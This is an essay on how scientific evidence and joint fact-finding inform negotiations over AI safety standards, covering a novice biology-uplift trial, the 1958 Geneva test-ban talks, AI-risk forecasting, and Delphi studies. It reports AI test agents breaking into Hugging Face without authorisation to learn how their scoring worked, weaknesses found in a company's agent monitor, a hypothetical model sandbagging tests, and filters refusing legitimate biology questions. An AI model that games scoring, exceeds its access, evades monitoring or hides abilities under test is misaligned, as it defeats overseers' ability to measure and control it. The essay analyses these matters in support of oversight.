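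The claim that values enter the findings is the most disputed. Douglas supports it with the history of a dioxin study that Dow Chemical toxicologists published in 1978. Regulators relied heavily on its counts of liver tumours in female rats. A pathologist re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a panel of seven did so for the paper industry in 1990. The three evaluations produced different counts. The panel could not agree on how to classify many abnormalities, so its members voted, and four votes out of seven counted as a "consensus". After the 1990 evaluation, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

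A pathologist has to call a borderline slide either harmless or cancer. The first choice risks exposing the public to a poison, and the second risks imposing needless costs on industry. Blinding the pathologist to the dose each rat received would normally stop her from favouring either side. Here it couldn't work fully, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, and most of the borderline cases came from those doses. An evaluator deciding whether a nearly complete cyberattack counts as a success is in a similar position.

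Douglas distinguishes a direct role for values, in which someone treats the desirability of a result as a reason to believe it, from an indirect role, in which the consequences of error affect how much evidence that person demands. She allows only the indirect role when scientists decide what is true. An evaluator's hope that a model is safe, for example, is not evidence that it is.

Even the indirect role of values may be avoidable. Henschen points out that many theorists believe value judgements affect how scientists justify their claims, and that the dispute is over whether they necessarily do. The pathologists could have reported clear tumours and borderline cases separately. An evaluator could likewise report three clear successes and four borderline ones in 100 runs, which puts the observed rate between 3% and 7% and leaves the drafters to decide how to count the four. She would still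 have to decide what counts as borderline, but much less would depend on that decision. The claim that values must enter every finding therefore looks too strong, though it is much easier to defend the claim that they usually enter the short summaries negotiators receive.

Douglas also argues that scientists ought to consider the consequences of error. People treat scientists' statements as authoritative, she says, so scientists share responsibility for mistakes whose effects they could have foreseen. She has called value-free science in areas that inform public policy "unacceptable science". But an evaluator in a negotiation who accepts this responsibility still has to decide whose values to use. If one evaluator privately considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm and another considers them equal, they may reach opposite verdicts on the same 60 runs. The negotiators would then mistake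 a disagreement about values for one about the model. An evaluator can take the consequences seriously by asking the parties how they weigh the two errors, or by giving the verdict under each party's weights.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

People have drawn both reassurance and concern from the same trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology, which makes it a good test of these distinctions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real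 laboratory, where they worked without instruction on harmless versions of tasks involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

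After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). Because they chose this analysis after the trial, it deserves less weight than the registered result, although other models they tried gave similar pooled estimates. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

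The paper's abstract says both that AI "did not substantially increase" completion and that it brought a "modest performance benefit". *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant. Values have very little influence on the counts of 4 and 5 but more on the choice of the word "modest", because a biosecurity official might not use it for a 40% increase.

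The researchers also faced a version of the pathologists' problem. After the trial, they lowered the threshold for successfully producing a virus to a fifth of its original level, because they had supplied too little DNA for participants to reach the original. They made the change before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not have used it to favour one side, though a critic can still question whether the new threshold is the right one.

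#### Disagreements about the facts

More evidence could settle much of the argument over the trial. Too few people finished for the main comparison to show much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

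People also disagree about whether the participants used the models well. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of struggling cells might have produced better advice. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, which is some evidence that lack of practice wasn't the problem. A trial that trained people for longer could test this directly.

However, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on biology tasks done at a computer. The two studies are compatible because answering questions about cells is different from keeping them alive. Which study better predicts the ability to make a weapon is also a factual question, but it is much harder to test safely.

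A forecasting study suggests that part of the wider dispute was about facts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The 77 included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists overestimated the most, at 30% and 40%.

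The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. Of the 65 forecasters who learned the results, 26 then lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved noticeably closer together. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, so some may have moved towards the group rather than the evidence.

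#### Disagreements about the burden of proof

Other disputes would remain even if everyone accepted the trial's numbers. Suppose a standard requires safeguards when AI raises novices' success rate by more than a set amount, and the party with the burden of proof must make its case with a 95% interval. The table applies the main result's interval, 0.24 to 2.62.

| Limit on the increase in novices' success | Developer must show that AI stays below it | Regulator must show that AI exceeds it |
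|---|---|---|
| Any increase | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| Twice the rate without AI | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| Three times the rate without AI | No safeguards | No safeguards |

If the drafters would tolerate any increase smaller than a tripling, the trial settles the matter, whoever has the burden of proof. If they set a lower limit, the outcome depends on who has that burden. Someone who says the trial "found no effect" and someone who says it "failed to rule out a doubling" are both correct, but they make different assumptions about who should have to prove their case.

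Under the cost rule, demanding 95% can change the decision. The pooled analysis gave a 78% probability that AI had made people at least slightly more likely to complete the core tasks. If the drafters think any increase justifies safeguards, and consider a false alarm and a miss equally bad, they should act at 78%. If they wait for 95%, they are treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss, the reverse of the ministry's view in the earlier example. Few people who ask for "statistically significant" evidence of danger would defend that ratio if asked.

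As with Jeffrey's vaccine, the evidence can be sufficient for one action and not for another. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), distinguishes when companies should start developing safeguards from when they must have them working reliably. Good filters take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to reveal a danger will be late. Developing them early wastes engineering time if the danger never appears. Requiring them on every release also hinders biologists, because filters sometimes refuse legitimate scientific questions. A weak result might therefore justify developing filters but not requiring them.

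The trial's models date from mid-2025, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The organiser proposes a new trial about every six months, with quicker benchmark tests for models released in between. For those models, somebody has to decide how much weight to give older trial results. The organiser thinks it may be tolerable to release them first and tighten the safeguards later, provided misuse is unlikely and the company can still change the safeguards. That doesn't work for irreversible releases, so a standard may need to put the burden of proof on the developer for those, even if it puts the burden on the regulator for others.

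## Joint fact-finding between parties who disagree

People who argue about the laboratory trial start from the same counts, but negotiators often have less in common. A developer may report that its model succeeds in 4% of test runs, while a government institute reports 8% from its own test, and each attacks the other's method. In joint fact-finding, opposed parties agree on the questions, methods and investigators before anyone gathers the facts.

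Mediators have mostly used joint fact-finding in disputes over planning and the environment. John Ehrmann and Barbara Stinson wrote a chapter on it for *The consensus building handbook* (1999), edited by Susskind, McKearnan and Thomas-Larmer. MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Joint Fact-Finding* describes a version in which the parties identify the critical questions, work out how to answer them, commission studies from experts they all trust, and evaluate the results together. The MIT group warns that this does not guarantee agreement, because the parties still hold different values. Some of the evidence for joint fact-finding comes from mediators who practise it. For example, Gamman, McCreary and Brooks (2001) reviewed a decade of their own firm's work in *Refining and testing joint fact-finding for environmental dispute resolution: Ten years of success*.

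For the invented cyber clause, the procedure could have five steps:

1. The parties agree on the questions. "Is the model dangerous?" is too vague, but "In how many of 200 runs does it complete the attack within three hours?" has an answer.
2. They choose the investigators together. The US executive order of June 2026 does the opposite, because it lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard for cyber capabilities and decide which models meet it. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres that take no money from developers.
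3. They fix the methods and everyone's access to the data.
4. They say in advance what each result would change.
5. They publish the findings, with any dissents.

The fourth step can expose a disagreement that the test would not settle. Suppose the model's true success rate is either 2% or 8%. The government gives the higher rate a 60% chance, and the developer gives it 10%. They run the test 200 times and the model succeeds five times, a result about 220 times as likely if the true rate is 2% than if it is 8%. Both should now put the chance of the higher rate below 1%, which almost closes their 50-percentage-point gap.

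But suppose the government also thinks a model with the higher rate has a 30% chance of recognising the test and holding back, so that it scores like the weaker one. After the same five successes, the government would still see about a 31% chance that the model has the higher rate, while a developer who rules out holding back would put that chance close to zero. If the parties had stated beforehand what five successes would mean to them, they could have added a check for holding back or skipped the test.

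Several other procedures resemble joint fact-finding. In 1967 the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what was later called a "science court", in which scientists would argue each side of a factual dispute before a panel of scientist-judges. The judges would rule on the facts and leave the policy to others. The two sides in a science court remain advocates, whereas joint fact-finding asks them to design one study together. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree do the study themselves, often when no decision depends on it. An expert assessment summarises existing research, usually without requiring the disputing parties to agree on anything.

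### The Geneva experts of 1958

The United States and the Soviet Union tried something close to joint fact-finding when they discussed a ban on nuclear tests. The Americans would not accept a ban without a system to detect cheating. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first rejected technical talks because he considered the ban a political matter. President Eisenhower replied that technical studies had to come first. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviets took this to mean that the talks were a formality before an inevitable treaty, while the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* recounts that the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, called the task purely scientific and expected the experts to need no political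 guidance.

The experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958. They had little trouble with tests in the air or the sea, but underground tests produce tremors much like those of earthquakes. The experts accepted only one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at each distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake should make it first move down at some stations. They had evidence from only one underground nuclear test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion in Nevada.

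The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. The head of the British delegation, William Penney, suggested 160 to 170 posts, which he believed could identify 90% of events down to five kilotons. Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on his plan. N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* gave the total as 170 to 180, probably because it included the ten ships Penney also wanted.

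Whether the threshold should be five kilotons or one depends on how much secret testing a government can tolerate, not on seismology, so the experts had settled part of the political question by compromise. They left other parts open. The report was ambiguous about who would work at the posts, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The delegations also disagreed about whether every suspicious event should lead to an inspection. The Soviets expected 20 such events a year and the Americans expected 100.

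In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, known as Hardtack II. The histories differ on how useful the tests were. Richards and Zavales count two explosions with enough seismic data to evaluate the proposed Geneva network, while Barth counts five that produced significant waves. The following January the Americans announced that the network would be reliable only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then raised the estimate of unidentifiable events from between 20 and 100 a year to between 700 and 3,000.

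The Americans had a scientific reason to revise their estimates. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the US experts, tells officials that the new data are considerably more reliable than Rainier's. But the minutes also record the argument that it would be better for public relations if the talks broke down over controls than over disarmament. Some officials could therefore welcome the bad news, whether or not it was accurate.

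The experts met again in late 1959 and disagreed about the same data. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko excluded readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away because he considered them unreliable at that distance, where a layer deep in the Earth weakens the waves. The Americans kept them. For the largest explosion, the Soviets calculated an average magnitude of 5.1 and the Americans 4.8. Each side also fitted its own formula relating the magnitude M to the yield Y in kilotons:

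United States: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas give nearly the same magnitude for a 20-kiloton explosion, 4.95 and 5.07, but differ by 0.55 for one kiloton. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each step down in magnitude, so the American formula implies about 3.5 times as many earthquakes that could be confused with a one-kiloton test. The Americans estimated 25,000 such earthquakes a year. The Soviets first estimated 7,400, close to what one would expect from the difference in formulas, and then lowered their figure to 3,000.

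Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet experts, treated the 1958 report as binding and dismissed the new data as "views". His team objected that the American seismographs were not the type the report specified. Fisk answered that no such instrument existed. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the American team included both supporters and opponents of a ban. He found no sign that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments or that Washington had told its scientists to disagree. The meeting produced a few shared recommendations and separate annexes for the Soviet, British and American views.

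Later measurements showed that the American estimates were much too pessimistic. The table uses figures from Richards and Zavales.

| Quantity | US estimate, 1959–60 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year in the USSR and China that could pass for a 5-kiloton test | 100 to 500 | About zero |
| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, worldwide | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Lowest magnitude a good global network can reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
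| Yield of a magnitude-4.75 test in Nevada | 19 kilotons | About 10 kilotons |
| Yield of a magnitude-4.75 test at the main Soviet site | 19 kilotons (same formula) | About 2.5 kilotons |

Both sides had assumed one formula would work everywhere. By later estimates, roughly 9,000 earthquakes a year are as strong as a one-kiloton test in Nevada, but only about 2,700 are as strong as one at the main Soviet site. The American estimate of 25,000 was too high for either place. The Soviet estimate of 3,000 was far too low for Nevada but about right for the Soviet site, where nobody had yet tested a bomb underground.

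An early clue to the difference between test sites came in March 1960, when the Soviets set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported seismic waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear test under Nevada conditions. The American physicist Albert Latter did not accept the claim because the Soviets gave no details to confirm it. If they had shared their recordings, both sides might have discovered this difference that year.

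The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Richards and Zavales believe that doubts about seismology did much to prevent a complete ban, though the governments also disagreed over inspections. The 1958 experts had agreed on a network but not on how to revise it, and within five months new data had put their report in dispute.

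### Forecasting AI risk together

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a disagreement about AI between people who, unlike the governments at Geneva, had no treaty or military interests at stake. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people with very different estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The sceptical group was nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The concerned group was 11 experts recommended by the wider effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

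The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. At the end, the sceptics' median estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%, and neither group had moved much towards the other.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap between their estimates by about one percentage point.

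Matthews, a journalist who wrote about the study, concluded that a lack of information or of exposure to other views could not explain the disagreement, because large amounts of both had changed participants' views so little. That seems right for these participants, although the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, and the concerned group did less than half as much work as the sceptics. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the team's journal article, refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration in its subtitle. The groups' forecasts were closer over a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, including extinction or a major fall in population.

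The result is less discouraging for standards than for debates about extinction by the end of the century. A government official who puts the risk of extinction at 20% and a company scientist who puts it at 0.12% could both want to know whether a model can copy itself, because a model that can is also harder to shut down after an ordinary accident. They could agree on the test, and perhaps on the safeguard, without agreeing on the risk of extinction.

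The scenario "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes AI rapidly taking over its own development. In the essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In late 2025 the two groups published a list of views they shared. They still disagreed about how soon far more powerful systems would arrive, but they all supported transparency, auditing and reporting by developers.

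### Who could see what after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August OpenAI published an account of the incident, and METR and the non-profit Redwood Research published another. The second account is the closest the frontier AI field has come to a joint investigation of a serious incident, although one party set most of the terms.

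Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe those terms. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such cases, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The three investigators spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They could request data and talk to staff but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, which they valued at about $400,000.

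OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators could state whether it had removed anything important without an agreed description, and they reported that it had not. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, but the public one could include only 30.

Access to more data changed what the investigators found. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it provided a broader set of 1,196, some of which they had already seen. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Ajeya Cotra as saying that the team's view "changed in big ways" over the six days. The investigation was originally planned for two days, and the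 team learned some of the main points only on the sixth.

Both reports found that large numbers of agents had acted together without authorisation. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be, because the investigators relied on OpenAI's data and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* drew on the investigators' work. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings.

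The outside work changed the account of the agents' motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described the agents' goal as stealing the test's solutions. Wijk and his co-authors concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Drafters who relied on the earlier account might have required companies to secure the solutions, which would have left most of the agents' motive in place.

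The scope of the investigation remained in dispute. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. The official period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later. They could not assess earlier incidents during training, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's safeguards and planned repairs. OpenAI acknowledged missing and failing to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The public therefore had OpenAI's account of how well it had behaved, but no comparable outside account.

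Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told the newspaper that the outside investigation had covered only a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". OpenAI replied that the collaboration had set an important precedent. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for the same access and editorial independence that the US agency investigating air crashes has, with legislation if companies refuse.

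The investigators wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern had affected their judgement in drafting and in negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. They also had too much to read and relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk called those tools "very credulous", because the agents' own reasoning often swayed them.

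Cotra published her interpretation on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, where she called the incident a major warning shot. Keeping her interpretation out of the report let readers accept the joint findings without having to agree with it.

In a second exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, with access to internal code and documents. They found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The evaluators had seen more than in the incident investigation but could tell the public less, so other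 parties to a negotiation would have had little to examine.

### An assessment without recommendations

Governments can also get a shared account of the evidence without asking opposed parties to investigate. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned a regular review of research on general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts guided the second edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback only. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed a draft, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

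The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. It leaves governments to judge which mistake is worse, which is part of the inductive-risk problem. This makes its findings easier to use in a negotiation, because delegates can cite them without committing to anyone's policy.

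The International AI Safety Report's choice of topics is less neutral. The first edition also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, but the second leaves them out to concentrate on "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI's capabilities. Bengio and colleagues explain that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, cover the wider concerns.

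Those are good practical reasons, but they do not settle what belongs on the list. The report still covers effects on jobs and human autonomy, and people could reasonably argue that AI's environmental effects are uncertain too. Selecting for what is new at the frontier gives new dangers priority over harms that are already widespread. A drafter who relied on the report would find a section on cyberattacks but none on discrimination, although Cohere's safety policy treats both as risks. The selection would influence which clauses get written first even if every finding in the report were accurate.

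The writers disclose the change, so readers can correct for it. Governments could go further by choosing the topics themselves and recording their reasons, while letting the writers decide what to conclude about each one.

### When a joint investigation narrows a dispute

Joint fact-finding needs a question that an investigation can answer before the parties must decide. An investigation can establish a model's success rate over 200 runs in that time, but not the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The answer must also be able to change at least one party's decision. A study that could only move the estimate from 12% to 20% would not change the decision of either the ministry or the developer, whose thresholds are 5% and 50%.

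Both sides have some reason to accept a fair method before a test, when neither knows for certain whom the result will favour. In 1959 the Soviets and Americans argued about which readings to exclude when each could already see how the exclusions would affect the result. Drafters of a cyber clause could agree beforehand that a model needs safeguards if it succeeds in more than 16 of 200 runs, is exempt if it succeeds in four or fewer, and gets another 200 runs if it falls in between. They would also need to agree beforehand on how to correct faulty tests, because evidence of a fault, like the Hardtack data, will probably emerge after they have signed.

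Each side must also be able to examine the underlying data. The parties can avoid publishing dangerous test questions by appointing reviewers they all trust to read them in private. But if one party selects the records, the others must rely on its judgment of what is relevant, as METR and Redwood had to with the first 285 transcripts.

Even a good procedure can fail if one party benefits from continued doubt. A developer that can release its model during the investigation may keep raising new questions, and so may a ministry that can block the release. The parties could set a deadline and agree on what happens if they miss it. For example, the safeguards might apply until the investigators finish, which gives the developer a reason to cooperate but gives the ministry little reason to hurry. Allowing release at the deadline would give the ministry a reason to cooperate but leave the developer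 little reason to hurry, so someone has to choose between these rules before the investigation starts.

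## Consensus and bargaining in practice

When an investigation ends, the parties still have to agree on a text. They can reach a consensus, in which their judgements converge, or strike a bargain, in which they trade concessions but still disagree. Most negotiations involve some of both, and the signed text usually looks the same either way.

Suppose a government and a developer are negotiating two clauses. One sets the cyber threshold at either 5% or 10% of runs, and the other gives companies either 3 or 30 days to report an incident. The government's evaluators think 5% is right, but their minister cares more about fast reporting. The developer can accept fast reporting but would find the lower threshold expensive. The table gives invented scores for how much each text benefits the government and burdens the developer.

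| Text | Value to the government | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 30 days | 2 | 6 |
| Halfway on both clauses | 4 | 4 |
| 10% and 3 days | 6 | 2 |
| 5% and 3 days | 8 | 8 |

Both sides do better with a 10% threshold and 3 days than by meeting halfway, so they have good reason to sign that text. An outsider who sees that the government's experts accepted a 10% threshold might conclude that they consider it safe, though none of them does.

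Whether a threshold came from consensus or bargaining matters when the evidence changes. Suppose a government and a developer agreed on a 10% success-rate threshold and a 3-day reporting deadline, and a new study shows that models with a 7% success rate are helping real attackers. If both sides chose 10% because they believed it was right, both now have a reason to lower it. If the government wanted 5% but accepted 10% in exchange for the deadline, the developer may ask for slower reporting in return for lowering the threshold. Another country that copies the threshold but not the deadline would adopt the government's concession without getting anything for it.

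To check whether a text reflects a bargain or a consensus, a mediator could privately ask each delegation how it would write each clause if that clause were the only one under negotiation. Answers close to the signed text would point to consensus. Delegations have a reason to refuse during the talks, though, because an honest answer shows how far they would move. Individual experts are easier to ask because they can answer anonymously and their answers bind nobody.

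### The Delphi method

The Delphi method collects expert opinion in rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the early 1950s. Khodyakov, in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method*, lists its main features as anonymity, repeated questioning, feedback to the participants and statistical summaries of their answers. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. The organisers then show everyone how the group answered, usually with the reasons people gave, and ask the questions again. People often use the method where direct evidence is missing.

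Anonymity makes it almost impossible for experts to give way on one question in return for support on another, because they don't know whom to approach and nobody could check that they kept their word. They can still exaggerate their answers. One exaggerated answer barely moves the median of 100, but 20 colleagues from the same industry could move it noticeably if they all exaggerated. Experts may also drift towards the group's answer just because it is the group's, which would look like consensus in the final figures although nobody had learned anything.

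Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the method to rank 24 risks from AI. They recruited 272 experts from academia, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. In the later rounds, the experts saw histograms of the earlier answers and the written reasons for them, without names. Their own previous answers were filled in for them, which saved time but may have discouraged them from changing those answers.

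The experts rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk, and how responsible those groups were for dealing with it, on scales from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues counted an item as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. For example, an item would count as a consensus if 62 of 100 experts answered 5, 29 answered 4 and nine answered 3. It would not count if 58 answered 5, 40 answered 4 and two answered 3, even though fewer answers would be more than one point from the median.

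By this rule, the experts agreed mostly at the ends of the scale, and Saeri and colleagues conclude that they agree most about who is highly vulnerable. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the pairings of a group and a risk with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

The scale probably produces part of this pattern. A median of 5, the top of the scale, means that at least about half the experts chose 5, so the item is already close to the required 60%. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee that half the experts chose 3. Suppose that experts' underlying judgements on every question follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. If the judgements centre on 3, about 38% of experts will answer 3 and 87% will answer from 2 to 4, so the item fails both parts of the rule. If they centre on 5.5, just beyond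 the end of the scale, about 84% will answer 5 and 98% will answer 4 or 5, so the item passes even though the experts disagree just as much.

The published averages can also suggest more agreement than there was. The panel's mean estimate was a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). A catastrophe could be, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The interval reflects uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual experts differed far more widely. Saeri and colleagues applied no consensus rule to these probabilities and report sharp disagreement about the worst outcomes. When they asked all the experts for their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

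The study is more useful for sorting disagreements. Saeri and colleagues consider the disputes over vulnerability largely empirical, since better evidence could show who is exposed to what. They consider the disputes over responsibility largely normative. For example, whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for harm done by its customers' AI agents depends on how people think blame should pass along a supply chain. Negotiators can use this distinction to decide which disputes to send to investigators and which to settle by bargaining or a vote.

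### Twenty-seven practices out of 32

A second Delphi study in 2026 dealt more directly with what a standard would contain. Its 121 participants, in four groups, considered 32 practices for evaluating AI and reached consensus on 27. The groups disagreed about checks before a run, holding back test data, and piloting the test, and their disagreements corresponded to their positions in the field.

The significance of an 84% agreement rate depends on the list of practices the panel considered. To compile such a list for *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues screened 748 papers, kept 52, and extracted 730 recommendations, which they sorted into a form suitable for a later Delphi. A list compiled this way contains only practices that someone has already recommended in print. Few of them will be bad, so a drafter learns less from high agreement than the percentage suggests.

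In Reuel and colleagues' framework, pre-run protocols, held-back data and pilots all belong to the stage before an evaluation begins. An evaluator can add a missing detail to a finished report in a few minutes, but can't pilot a test after running it. Holding back data also costs money, because somebody has to write questions that developers never see, and it requires developers to accept results they can't fully check. Reuel and colleagues left most of this stage out of their reporting cards. They reasoned that documenting decisions that leave no published trace would burden evaluators and discourage them from using the cards, so they pointed to preregistration and similar systems instead.

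None of this shows that the groups disagreed because of cost. People who run tests may know of practical reasons against a pilot that people who only read the results don't. But researchers have long understood the purpose of pilots and held-back test sets, so scientific uncertainty is a less likely explanation for this disagreement than it would be for one about tests of whether a model is hiding its abilities.

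In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on what AI companies should do to make their systems safer and found broad agreement. *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, by two reviewers, rated the work highly but questioned how the survey had selected its respondents and statements. It also pointed out that agreeing with a practice in the abstract is different from putting it into effect. Experts can agree that companies should commission outside tests without settling how many weeks the testers should get or whether a bad result should stop a release.

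### What the government institutes agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which the government institutes belong, has to agree in the open. After a meeting in San Diego at the end of 2025, its members published eight areas of consensus and five open questions in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them. The members agreed that evaluators should:

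- say beforehand what an evaluation is for;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- suit the test conditions to the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use;
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- give estimates of uncertainty and consider whether results hold outside the test;
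- take different languages and cultures into account.

Several of these principles leave difficult decisions for later. The members agreed that evaluators should be transparent, but left open what to share and what to withhold. They considered report templates useful, but could not agree on how flexible the templates should be. They wanted evaluators to look for serious problems even when resources are short, but did not settle which measures should come first when evaluators can't afford them all. They also left open whether evaluations need a risk model, which is similar to a threat model.

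The US member's announcement, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, calls the result a "preliminary consensus" and says that the agency will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. An institute can do that and still be sincere about measurement, but its delegates are then negotiators as well as scientists. Readers can't tell from the list whether an item is missing because the evidence was weak or because a government objected.

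In July the network turned the principles into a longer guide for outside evaluators. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that a computer can mark, mainly of what models can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, of AI agents, of how a model tends to behave, and of how much a model helps people do something. It also leaves out how to interpret results and how to build a new test. It therefore doesn't cover most of the field's disputes, including those over METR's treatment of cheating agents and the laboratory trial with novices.

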